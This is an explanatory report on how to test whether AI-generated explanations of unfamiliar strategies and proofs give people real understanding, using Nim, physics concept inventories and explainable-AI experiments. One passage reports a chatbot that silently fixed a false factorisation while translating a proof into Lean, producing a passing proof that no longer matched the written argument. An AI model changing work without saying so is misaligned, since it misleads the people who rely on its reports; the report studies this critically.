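# Testing whether AI explanations of unfamiliar strategies produce real human understanding

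## What it means to understand a strategy found by an AI

An AI system can find a strategy that people did not know and would rarely have found unaided, such as a plan for winning a game, a procedure for locating a fault in a circuit, or a method of proof. A strategy here means a rule or plan for choosing actions across many situations, rather than a single action or answer. Someone usually has to approve an unfamiliar strategy before anyone relies on it. That person may have seen the strategy work but cannot retrace how the system found it, so they have only the explanation to rely on. An explanation here means anything the learner is given to convey the strategy, whether words, worked examples, demonstrations or lines of play.

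An explanation can convince people without helping them understand. To find out whether people have understood, researchers give them an unaided test, which they take without the explanation or the AI. This work belongs partly to explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems intelligible to their users, and partly to an older philosophical debate about what understanding is.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

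Mathematics provides the clearest recent cases of correctness without understanding, because a computer can verify a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows logically from axioms and earlier steps. If the whole file passes, the theorem holds, whether or not any person has followed the argument.

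On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error, and revised fourteen more. Lean proofs don't show whether a person can learn anything from the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among the solved ones and tried to read the paper. He said that if it had reached him as a journal editor, it would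 have gone "straight into the bin".

A starker example came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional write-up. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. Although the proof passed this check, Alpöge himself admits that he does not yet understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

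Understanding a proof is different from having a certificate that it is correct. One paper in the October release proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Some weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. Shortening a proof that much requires understanding which steps are essential and which are routine, and running the checker again would not have shown him this.

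The text that people read may also fail to describe what passed the check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, based on the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the factorisation gives −1, but the polynomial gives 1.) The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a Lean proof that passed. Anyone who thought this confirmed the written argument would have been wrong.

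Bastounis and his co-authors found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, the written version bounds one quantity using four additional derivatives, while the Lean code needs five, because the two arguments sum different series. They argue that the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not claim the proof is wrong. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

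Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that twenty-five leading mathematicians protested in an open letter that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Mathematicians can at least use a proof assistant's kernel to check that a proof is correct. A treatment plan or a trading rule has no such check, so people who must approve one may depend on the AI's explanation both to believe that it works and to understand why.

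### A small example: the game of Nim

The game of Nim can illustrate these ideas. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Although the mathematician Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901, Nim can stand in for an AI's discovery here because its winning strategy is short and exact, newcomers seldom guess it, and anyone can check an answer with a pencil. The example is not evidence about how people learn.

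To find the winning move, write each heap size as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), then make the move that leaves every power appearing an even number of times across the heaps. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

- 3 = 2 + 1
- 4 = 4
- 5 = 4 + 1

The 4 and the 1 each appear twice, but the 2 appears only once. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 removes the lone 2 and leaves 1, 4 and 5, so every remaining power appears twice. This is the only winning move among the twelve legal moves from 3, 4, 5.

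The strategy wins by always leaving the opponent a balanced position, meaning one in which every power appears an even number of times. Any move from a balanced position upsets the balance, because it changes exactly one heap and so makes the count of at least one power odd. From an unbalanced position, a player can always restore the balance. The player finds the largest power with an odd count and chooses a heap that contains it, then removes from that heap every odd-count power it contains and adds every odd-count power it lacks. The heap loses the largest of these powers and gains less than that in total, so it shrinks and the move is legal. Taking the last object leaves an empty table, which is balanced, so a player who leaves a balanced position on every turn will take the last object.

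### Understanding as a set of abilities

Someone who has only memorised "from 3, 4, 5, play 3 to 1" knows the right move in that position but does not understand Nim. A test can measure understanding only through what people do, so the working definition is that a person understands a strategy if, without help, they can predict what follows from it, apply it to new cases, and name its failure conditions, the circumstances in which it stops working or should not be used. In Nim, that would include seeing that the opponent has no winning reply to 3 to 1, finding the move from 2, 5 and 6 (5 to 4), and recognising that the strategy gives no winning move to a player who must move from 1, 4 and 5.

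Philosophers reached similar definitions for their own reasons. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) gives perhaps the most detailed list. On her account, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Hills distinguishes this from knowing the reason because a reliable person said so. A person can learn from testimony that balance wins at Nim without necessarily gaining these abilities. The feeling of having followed an explanation relates to only one item on her list, the one that a fluent explanation produces most easily.

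In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward ties explanation to what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. On his account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed had someone intervened on the factors behind it. Suppose the heap of 4 in the example had been 6. The position 3, 6, 5 is already balanced, so the player to move has no winning move. A person who has only memorised the move will still reduce the heap of 3 to 1 and lose to a good opponent. Changing one heap therefore distinguishes that person from someone who knows what the move was for.

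Both accounts allow for a player who works through the powers of two by rote and gets every move right without any sense of what the arithmetic achieves. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks developed a criterion in 2005 that addresses this case, and de Regt extended the account in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). By this criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without an exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed vessel raises the pressure, because the molecules strike the walls harder and more often. Similarly, a Nim player can see without using powers of two that two equal heaps of any size are lost for whoever has to move, because the opponent can copy every move in the other heap.

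Mario Krenn and colleagues took up this criterion in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), where they ask whether an AI could understand something and pass that understanding to a human expert. In the test they sketch, a human or AI teacher explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then examines the student and teacher separately. If the referee cannot tell them apart by the quality of their explanations in various contexts, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. Krenn and colleagues want to judge whether the AI understands, but for someone deciding whether to approve a strategy, the useful part is the examination of the student, which can be done without settling that question.

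In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed sorting learning systems into three grades, which Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) restate in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Weak machine learning improves its performance from data but explains nothing. Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned in symbols that a person can read, such as a rule or a short program. Ultra-strong machine learning must also produce explanations that measurably raise people's performance on new cases above what they reach by studying examples on their own.

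A Nim program that wins more games each week meets Michie's weak criterion for machine learning, and it meets the strong criterion if it also prints the powers-of-two rule. It is ultra-strong if people who read the rule then play better than people who spent the same time on sample games. The explanatory effect is the difference between the two groups' mean scores. A readable rule does not guarantee better play. When Ai and colleagues tried to teach people to pick the most informative test for a faulty circuit, automatically generated explanations gave no advantage over self-study, although language models acting as judges had rated them as the better explanations.

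### Skill that people cannot put into words

Experts pose a problem for defining understanding by abilities, because they can often do things well that they cannot explain. Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still counts "tacit experimental understanding" among the things in which human scientists surpass AI systems. In a laboratory study by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984), people ran a simulated sugar factory. Practice made them better at controlling it but no better at answering questions about it, while verbal instruction improved only their answers.

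If that pattern holds for strategies that an AI has found, asking people to explain a strategy in their own words will fail those who have the skill but lack the vocabulary, and pass those who have learned only the vocabulary. A better test would have people act (choose a move, predict a result, decline to use the strategy where it does not apply) and score their explanations separately. The grandmasters who learned concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero, for instance, showed what they had learned by choosing moves.

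The objection applies less to someone who approves a strategy for others to use. That person has to tell the others when to stop using it, and skill that can't be put into words doesn't help much with that. Hills's list, which includes explaining in one's own words, may be too strict a standard for a player but about right for a supervisor.

### Predicting the AI, predicting the outcome, judging the strategy

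"Understanding the AI's strategy" can mean knowing what the AI will do, what the strategy brings about, or whether it is a good strategy. People can know one of these without knowing the others.

Suppose a Nim program has to move from heaps of 1, 4 and 5. The position is balanced, so every move loses against correct play. Suppose also that in such positions the program always takes one object from the largest heap. A person who has watched it for an afternoon will predict this reliably, which is useful for supervising the program but gives no insight into Nim. Another person may know exactly what balance achieves and still mispredict the program because it has a bug.

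Whether the strategy works depends on the players' goal. Under the ordinary rules, restoring the balance guarantees a win. In another version of Nim, whoever takes the last object loses, and the same strategy can turn a winning position into a losing one. From heaps of 1, 1 and 2, a player following it clears the heap of 2. The opponent then takes one of the two remaining objects, and the player has to take the last. Reducing the heap of 2 to 1 would have won. A person could predict all the strategy's moves without having considered which version is being played.

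Each kind of knowledge also needs its own standard for marking answers. If the question is what the AI will do, the correct answer is what it does, including its mistakes. If the question is what the strategy leads to, the examiner has to play it out or prove the result. If the question is whether the strategy is good, the examiner needs a standard that does not come from the AI, since otherwise a person gets full marks for agreeing with a mistake. People can become very good at predicting a system that is wrong, so a high score on the first kind of question is a poor reason for approving anything.

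### Informative and persuasive explanations

Agreement is also the easiest response for a poor explanation to produce. An explanation is informative if it helps people accept more of the sound recommendations and reject more of the unsound ones. It is persuasive if it makes them more likely to agree. Many good explanations are both, but an explanation can be persuasive without being informative.

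Bad writing used to give readers some warning of a bad argument. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a Fields medallist, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write mathematics terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. A wrong argument from a language model can be as well written as a right one.

An invented example from the game of Nim shows the difference between agreeing with a program and understanding its strategy. A program recommends ten moves in ten positions; five of them win and five lose. A beginner approves three of the winning moves and three of the losing ones, which is no better than guessing. After one explanation, the beginner approves all ten. Given a different explanation instead, the beginner approves the five winning moves and rejects the rest. Measured by agreement, the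 first explanation did better, because it raised approvals from six to ten while the second lowered them to five. But only the second taught the beginner to tell winning moves from losing ones. If all ten moves had been winning ones, both explanations could have led to ten approvals, and counting approvals would not have revealed this difference.

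## Building the test: questions, answer key and comparison groups

A learner who has learned a simpler, wrong rule will pass any test on which that rule happens to give the right answers, just as a beginner who approves every move gets full marks when every move wins. Test writers therefore have to start from the rules people might learn by mistake.

### Questions that separate rival rules

A Nim player who skims an explanation of balanced positions might come away with the rule "leave two equal heaps". Two heaps balance only when they are equal, so this rival rule finds the winning move in every two-heap position that has one. This player and someone who had mastered the powers of two would therefore both get full marks on a test of two-heap positions, however many it included.

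From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, no single move leaves two equal heaps and nothing else. The closest this player can get is to make two of the three heaps equal, for instance by reducing the 5 to 4. The opponent then removes the heap of 3, leaves 4 and 4, and wins. But adding a third heap does not always expose the mistake. From 3, 3 and 5, the player removes the 5, leaves two equal heaps and wins, which is also the move the full strategy requires.

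Another learner might generalize the worked example from 3, 4, 5 into the rule "cut the smallest heap to 1". Here is how both rival rules perform on four positions.

| Position | Winning move | "Leave two equal heaps" | "Cut the smallest heap to 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7 | 7 to 4 | 7 to 4 (right) | 4 to 1 (wrong) |
| 3, 3, 5 | clear the 5 | clear the 5 (right) | 3 to 1 (wrong) |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 to 1 | 5 to 4 (wrong) | 3 to 1 (right) |
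| 2, 5, 6 | 5 to 4 | 6 to 5 (wrong) | 2 to 1 (wrong) |

Only the position 2, 5, 6 distinguishes the full strategy from both rival rules at once. Wrong answers to it are also useful, because a player who changes 6 to 5 has probably learned a different rule from a player who changes 2 to 1. A test needs several positions like this, because anyone can find one winning move by luck.

For a game as small as Nim, a researcher can write each rival rule as a short program, run it on thousands of positions and keep the positions where it differs from the strategy. Thinking of the rival rules is harder, because the people who write the test know the strategy well and struggle to imagine how it looks to someone who half understands it. Physics teachers had this problem decades ago, and their solution is a good model.

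### Wrong options built from known misconceptions

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students have grasped Newton's concept of force. Its wrong options correspond to 28 common misconceptions about motion, so each mistake can suggest to the teacher what a student misunderstands. In one question, a heavy truck hits a small car. Students can answer that the truck exerts the greater force, that the car does, that only the truck exerts a force, that neither does and the car gets smashed because it is in the way, or that the two forces are equal. The last answer is correct, by Newton's third law. A student who says the truck exerts the greater force probably believes that greater mass means greater force, and one who chooses "in the way" probably thinks that obstacles exert no force at all.

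More than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students took the test. Most physics professors at first thought the questions were too trivial to be informative, then were shocked by how their own students did. In regular Arizona high-school classes, 612 students averaged 27% before the course and 48% after it. In a regular course at Arizona State University, the average rose only from 52% to 63%.

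According to Hestenes and colleagues, students with moderate scores on the Inventory may do well on conventional tests and get good grades in physics, because they can put numbers into an equation, or even do harder algebra, with very little grasp of force. Their published scores support this only indirectly. The researchers also gave a problem-solving test, but it too required the basic concepts, and every class that took both tests did worse on it than on the Inventory. Still, the same concern applies to Nim, where a player can apply the powers of two by rote. A test of understanding should therefore include some questions that need no calculation, such as who wins from heaps of 60 and 60.

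Question 19 of the Inventory was meant to show whether students knew how several forces on an object combine. Most students got it right, but Hestenes and colleagues realised afterwards that someone who believed that the strongest force alone determines the motion would choose the same answer, and they concluded that the question could be dropped. Interviews with 20 students showed that the problem was more widespread. Students who had the right concept rarely chose a wrong option, but students who lacked it fairly often chose the right one for a wrong reason. A score on the Inventory is therefore an upper bound on what the student understands, except perhaps for scores above about 80%.

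Interviews also show whether people misread the questions. Hestenes and colleagues threw out two interesting problems because students misread them more often than not. Even when everyone reads a question correctly, their answers can depend on its wording. Students kept answering one question as if heavier objects fall faster long after they had learned to answer another question about falling objects that was closer to what teachers discuss in class. Each idea therefore needs more than one question, and at least one should look unlike anything in the explanation.

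The Inventory drew on about a decade of research into students' beliefs. No such research exists for a strategy that an AI system found last month. Researchers can instead teach a pilot group, let them answer questions freely and explain their reasons, and use their most common mistakes as the wrong options for the next group. They also have to keep the finished questions out of the teaching material, because students can memorise the answers even to a conceptual test.

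### Choosing the answer key

The examiner can mark answers against a proven solution, to measure whether people can use the strategy, or against the AI's own choices, to measure whether they agree with the AI. Where both keys exist, it is worth marking every answer against each. Suppose a Nim program blunders in two positions out of ten. A learner who scores 10 against the program's moves and 8 against the solution has copied the blunders. A learner with the reverse scores has learned how to win and would be better at supervising the program.

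Many strategies have no proof that could serve as the answer key. Nobody has solved chess, for example, so the best key available is often the move a strong program chooses. An examiner can improve this key a little by playing out each position many times against strong opponents and dropping questions where the program's move does no better than the alternatives. The remaining questions still partly test agreement with the program, and the examiner should state this in the write-up.

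A key that lists only one answer can also be unfair. In Nim with heaps of 4, 5 and 6, a player can win by reducing 4 to 3, 5 to 2 or 6 to 1. If the program plays 6 to 1 and the examiner uses that move as the key, learners who choose either of the other winning moves will be marked wrong. The simplest remedies are to accept every winning move or to use only positions that have one.

The examiner can give partial marks when answers range from excellent to useless. In their trial on faulty circuits, Ai and colleagues scored each choice of test by how much uncertainty it would remove about where the fault lay. The best available test scored 1 and an uninformative one scored 0, so equally good tests earned equal marks.

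Partial marks make a score harder to interpret, though. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) asked people to order fruit by weight using a balance scale. They scored each answer by its rank correlation with the true order, which runs from 1 for a perfect answer to −1 for an exactly reversed one. They halved any negative value and dropped the minus sign, so that a reversed order still earned some credit. In their example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has one item out of place and scores 0.657, while the nearly reversed order 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 scores 0.386. Because no answer can score below zero, people who ordered the fruit at random would average well above zero.

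### Matching difficulty and fixing the chance level

Researchers who compare scores before and after teaching need two tests that are equally hard. Using the same questions twice guarantees this but lets people remember their answers. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) taught people a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It made the second test by rotating and flipping the boards from the first, so they looked different but were exactly as hard. The drawback is that people had already seen every position in the second test in another orientation, so a good score doesn't show that they could handle new positions.

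Doubling every heap can disguise a Nim position. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. With heaps of 6, 8 and 10, it is to reduce the heap of 6 to 2, for the same reason. But the first position has 12 legal moves and the second has 24, so a random guess is half as likely to be right in the second. Offering four moves for each position, only one of them winning, makes the chance of guessing correctly 25% in both.

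Where no such method is available, half the participants can take version A first and the other half version B. If A is easier, gains will look too small for the people who took it first and too large for the others, and these errors cancel in the average. PER-Central's *Materials Similar to Common Concerns About the Force Concept Inventory* lists a study that divided the Inventory into two equivalent half-length tests, which would suit this design.

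A test given before the lessons can also teach people something. In the fruit-sorting study, everyone learned both to merge two ordered rows into one and to sort a jumbled row, but half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. An initial test on sorting would have given everyone some practice at it before either lesson, spoiling the comparison between the two orders. Ai and colleagues instead used eight minutes of abstract picture puzzles, which could show whether the groups were equally able but not how much anyone already knew about sorting.

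The number of questions matters as much as the chance level. Someone who guesses on five questions with four options each has about a 37% chance of scoring at least 40%. With twenty such questions, that chance falls to about 10%. A learner's score of 40% is therefore weak evidence of understanding on a short test, but becomes somewhat stronger evidence as the test gets longer.

Guessing also makes it harder to compare scores on easy and hard questions in the game that Ai, Muggleton and colleagues used. Ai's slides for *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* include example positions with three, five and seven free squares, for wins in one, two and three moves. If each position has only one correct move, someone guessing will be right a third, a fifth and a seventh of the time. They will be right more often if several moves win. A score of 50% on the three-move questions may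 therefore reflect more skill than 50% on the one-move questions, so researchers should compare groups only on the same kind of question.

### Choosing the comparison group

People may score higher after an explanation than before it because of the explanation, or because they have also had practice, seen examples or got used to the screen. The study that taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero compared their scores before and after, with no comparison group, so it could not separate these causes. Each type of comparison group rules out a different cause.

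| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before teaching | They already knew the strategy | Practice, feedback, familiarity with the test |
| Self-study of the same examples | Practice and learning from examples | Extra reading time and attention |
| A dummy explanation | Extra reading time and attention | Whether a better explanation exists |
| An expert's explanation | The strategy is too hard for these people to learn from any explanation | Whether either explanation beats the examples alone |

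The self-study group is the most important of these, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. This group and the group that gets the explanation should have the same examples, feedback and amount of time, and researchers should assign people to them at random. If people choose their own group, the more enthusiastic ones may choose the explanation, and better results due to their enthusiasm will look like an effect of the explanation.

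A dummy explanation matches the real one in length and appearance but contains nothing that would help with another question. For the Nim move 3 to 1, it might truthfully say: "This move leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which puts you in a strong position and your opponent under pressure." If people who read such sentences do as well as those who read about powers of two, the real explanation is working by holding readers' attention. In the fruit-sorting study, the groups without explanations saw blank boxes in their place, which kept the screen layout the same but gave those groups nothing to read.

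Including a group that reads an expert's explanation helps show why an AI's explanation failed. If people learn from the expert's explanation but not from the AI's, the problem is the AI's explanation. If they learn from neither, the strategy may be too hard for them or the lesson too short. In the circuit trial, 40 people studied on their own, 62 read AI-written explanations and 42 read an expert's.

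### Calculating the explanatory effect

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues write the explanatory effect as

E_ex = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the explanation group's mean accuracy on new questions and C is the self-study group's. In their experiment, the explanation group saw the examples as well. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is positive and harmful if it is negative. In practice, researchers also need a statistical test to tell either result from chance.

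Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 120 beginners to four groups of 30 and gives them all a 12-question Nim test. Each question offers four moves, only one of which wins. The groups' mean scores, invented for this example, are as follows:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Examples and a dummy explanation | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Examples and the AI's explanation | 3.0 | 9.0 |
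| Examples and an expert's explanation | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Everyone started at 3.0, the score expected from guessing. People who read the AI's explanation gained six questions, reaching 9.0, while people who had only the examples gained four, reaching 7.0. E_ex is therefore 2.0 questions, or about 17 percentage points. Half a question of that difference seems to come from having something to read, since the dummy explanation produced it too. Judging by the expert's score, a better explanation could add another question.

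Group size determines how far to trust the 2.0-question difference. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 questions, the 95% confidence interval with 30 people per group runs from about 0.5 to 3.5. With ten per group, it would run from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the explanation could have lowered scores. The half-question difference between the dummy explanation and the examples is too small to establish even with 30 people per group.

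### The Island Game

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues first used ordinary noughts and crosses in trials with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers. Explanations had no consistent effect in any of the three groups. Most participants already played reasonably well. The researchers concluded that the adults knew the game too well to improve much, and that the pupils could not cope with so much information. The researchers then disguised the game so that participants would start with more to learn.

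The Island Game has three islands, each divided into three territories, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. Two players take turns claiming territories, and the first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource wins. The nine territories correspond to the squares of noughts and crosses, and each island or resource to one of the eight winning lines. Because the territories can appear in any arrangement, few players are likely to recognise the game.

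The explanations came from a program called MIPlain, which learned winning rules by playing and expressed them as short logic programs. Its rules rely on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in one move, the player completes a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, so the opponent cannot block both. To win in three, the player makes one pair, which forces the opponent to block it, and reaches a position that wins in two. The researchers translated the rules into sentences and pictures, with some adjustments by hand.

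All participants learned the rules of the game and the idea of a pair. They then took a test of 15 positions, five for each length of win, and chose the best move in each. Next, they trained on nine more positions, choosing between two moves each time. After each choice, everyone saw which move was correct. The explanation group also saw why the correct move worked and what would follow from the wrong one. The second test used the 15 positions from the first, rotated or flipped.

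The main analysis included 58 of the 90 online participants, 29 in the explanation group and 29 in the self-study group. The researchers kept only people whose first scores were within one standard deviation of the average, which excluded those who already played well and those who seemed to be struggling with the screen. A different subset of 30, split evenly between the two groups, also described their strategies in writing. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, shrank to seven with explanations and two without, too few to support any conclusion.

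The online explanation group did better than the self-study group on two-move wins (p = 0.028), having started at a similar level. There was no benefit on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the groups again started level, but the explanation group did worse after training (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues give the group means only in a chart, and the p-values do not show how many more or fewer questions people got right because of the explanations.

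The harm on three-move wins is the most striking result, but their account of it is ambiguous. In the summary they call it worse performance than unaided learning, which would make E_ex negative. In the results they describe a fall in the explanation group's own score after it received the explanations. If the p-value is for that fall, it doesn't by itself show that the explanations did harm, because fatigue at the end of a session of up to an hour could have lowered the self-study group's score too.

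### The cognitive window

To account for these results, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window", in which explaining a rule can help people only if the rule falls within limits on its length and on the effort of carrying it out.

The limit on length assumes that a learner searches through possible rules, and that there are more of them to search as rules get longer. For a rule of n clauses (separate if-then statements), the number of possibilities is

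B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

where p is the number of basic concepts, m is the number of templates that a clause can follow, and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game there were two concepts (making a move and counting pairs), four templates and at most two conditions. Each extra clause therefore multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. If a rule needs more clauses than a group of people can grasp, the prediction is that explaining it will do harm.

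To set the limit on effort, the researchers count the symbols that someone has to handle while applying a rule. Finding one legal move on a noughts and crosses board takes 34 units on this count: 12 for the question, 21 for the question with its answer filled in and 1 for confirming it. They predict that a rule will help only if its total is lower than the total for working out the move from the rules of the game alone. Counting pairs means the player doesn't have to look several moves ahead, so it reduces the effort for two-move and three-move wins but not for one-move wins.

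| Win in | Short enough? | Saves effort? | Result of explaining the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | Yes | No | No benefit |
| Two moves | Yes | Yes | Better than self-study |
| Three moves | No | Yes | Worse |

The apparently perfect fit covers only three kinds of question, and the limit on length was based on results from the same experiment. Ai and colleagues set it at two clauses for the online participants and four for the students, after seeing how much of the three-move rule people could describe in writing. Written descriptions measure what people can put into words, which may be less than they can use. Nobody described a three-move win well, yet in both online groups about half of the moves that people tried to describe were correct. The true proportion may have been higher, because the researchers had favoured wrong and hesitant moves when choosing which ones to ask about.

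Rule length is also confounded with difficulty. Only the three-move rule, with seven clauses, is over the limit, and three-move positions are the hardest and require the most looking ahead. Any theory that explanations fail on hard problems would fit the table equally well. The lack of benefit on one-move wins also has a simpler explanation, since people who have just learned the rules can usually spot a winning line themselves.

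The statistical evidence is stronger for the harm on three-move wins than for the benefit on two-move wins. Testing three kinds of question gives three chances to find a difference by luck, so a standard correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 0.05 to about 0.017. Of these two results, only the harm meets the lower threshold.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanation did harm because people learned only part of the three-move rule. This could probably be tested with the methods for rival rules, but it would require recording which wrong moves people made, not just counting them. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" will often have several moves that do so, not all of which win. If the explanation group's mistakes were mostly moves of this kind, while the self-study group's were more varied, partial learning would be a good explanation of the harm.

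The fruit-sorting study tested the cognitive window again. The rule for merging two rows offered no shortcut, so the researchers predicted that explaining it would not help. They analysed 79 of 124 online participants, in four groups of 19 or 20. They found no significant effect of explanations on merging and counted the prediction as confirmed. But a study of this size, comparing about 40 people with explanations to about 40 without, would miss a real benefit of 0.4 standard deviations more than half the time, so the null result is only weak support for the prediction. The study could detect larger effects, and it found that people who learned merging before sorting were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001).

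A better experiment would keep the problem the same and change the explanation. Researchers could first measure how many clauses of a rule other people from the same population can follow. They would then teach the three-move win in two ways: with all seven clauses, and with a shorter rule in which people first learn to recognise a named position that wins in two moves. If length causes the harm, the harm should disappear with the shorter rule. If people do equally badly with both rules, the difficulty lies in the position itself, and the cognitive window does not explain it.

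## Testing whether people can predict what follows

The Island Game tested people by having them choose moves. An examiner can also fix the move and ask what comes next, or ask what the AI will do in a given position. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two such tests, which correspond to forward and counterfactual prediction. Most later experiments on whether explanations help people predict an AI system use one or the other.

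### Forward and counterfactual questions

A forward question describes a situation and asks what will follow. For example, a player in Nim reduces a heap from 3 to 1, leaving heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the examiner asks who wins with best play. The answer is the player who has just moved, because the position is balanced. The examiner could instead ask which move a particular program will make from there.

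In a counterfactual question, the tester changes one thing about a case the learner has already seen and asks what difference it makes. Suppose the learner knows that 1, 4, 5 is a losing position for the opponent, who has to move. The tester could ask for the right reply if the opponent cuts the 4 to 2. The answer is to cut the 5 to 3, which leaves the balanced position 1, 2, 3.

A learner can answer that question correctly without understanding the strategy. The opponent took two objects, so a learner who always takes as many as the opponent did will also reduce the 5 to 3. The examiner can detect this by also asking what happens if the opponent reduces the 4 to 3 instead. Copying then reduces the 5 to 4, which loses, and the right reply is to reduce it to 2.

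Testers can also ask people to make the change themselves. For example, they could show a learner heaps of 3, 4 and 5 and ask them to change one heap so that the player to move loses. The learner could change the 3 to 1, the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7. A guess is less likely to be right here than on a question about who wins, which a coin toss gets right half the time.

### Predicting a classifier's output

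In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the forward test, people see an input with an explanation and predict the model's output for that same input. Many explanations reveal the output, so people may score well just by reading the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020) removed this flaw in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by explaining some inputs and testing people on others.

They used two small neural networks. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, ten of whom came back for a second session. The forward test had four steps:

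1. Participants studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the model's prediction.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They put the explanations away and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The counterfactual test was shorter:

1. Participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with the correct label, the model's prediction and a slightly altered version of the input.
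2. They predicted the model's output on each altered version.
3. They predicted again with an explanation of the model's original prediction in front of them.

Only the forward test is unaided, since people taking the counterfactual test could read the explanation as they answered.

Both networks were right more than 80% of the time, so a participant could have scored well by working out the correct label and ignoring the model. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the model was right half the time. They also chose alterations that changed the model's output in about half the cases.

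The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the features that mattered most near a given input, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a condition that makes the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows the most similar case the model has stored, and the decision-boundary method shows small edits that would flip the output. A composite explanation combined all four. Before seeing any explanations, people correctly predicted 69.7% of outputs in the forward test (1,103 responses) and 63.1% in the counterfactual test (1,063 responses). The table shows the change afterwards in percentage points, first by type of test and then, for the same responses, by type of data.

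| Explanation | Forward | Counterfactual | Film reviews | Income table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.7 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 11.3* |
| Anchor | 0.9 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | 9.5* | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | 2.5 | −1.9 | 5.3 |
| Composite | −2.1 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Only the two starred gains are statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME and p = 0.032 for the prototypes), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for twenty comparisons. The estimates are also so imprecise that many of the results near zero are compatible with a useful effect. LIME's gain on the income table, for example, could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points.

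Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the rounds to the explanations alone, but people also had more practice by the second round. In both tests they answered the same questions again, and in the forward test they also saw the examples again. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would have shown how much people improve from practice alone.

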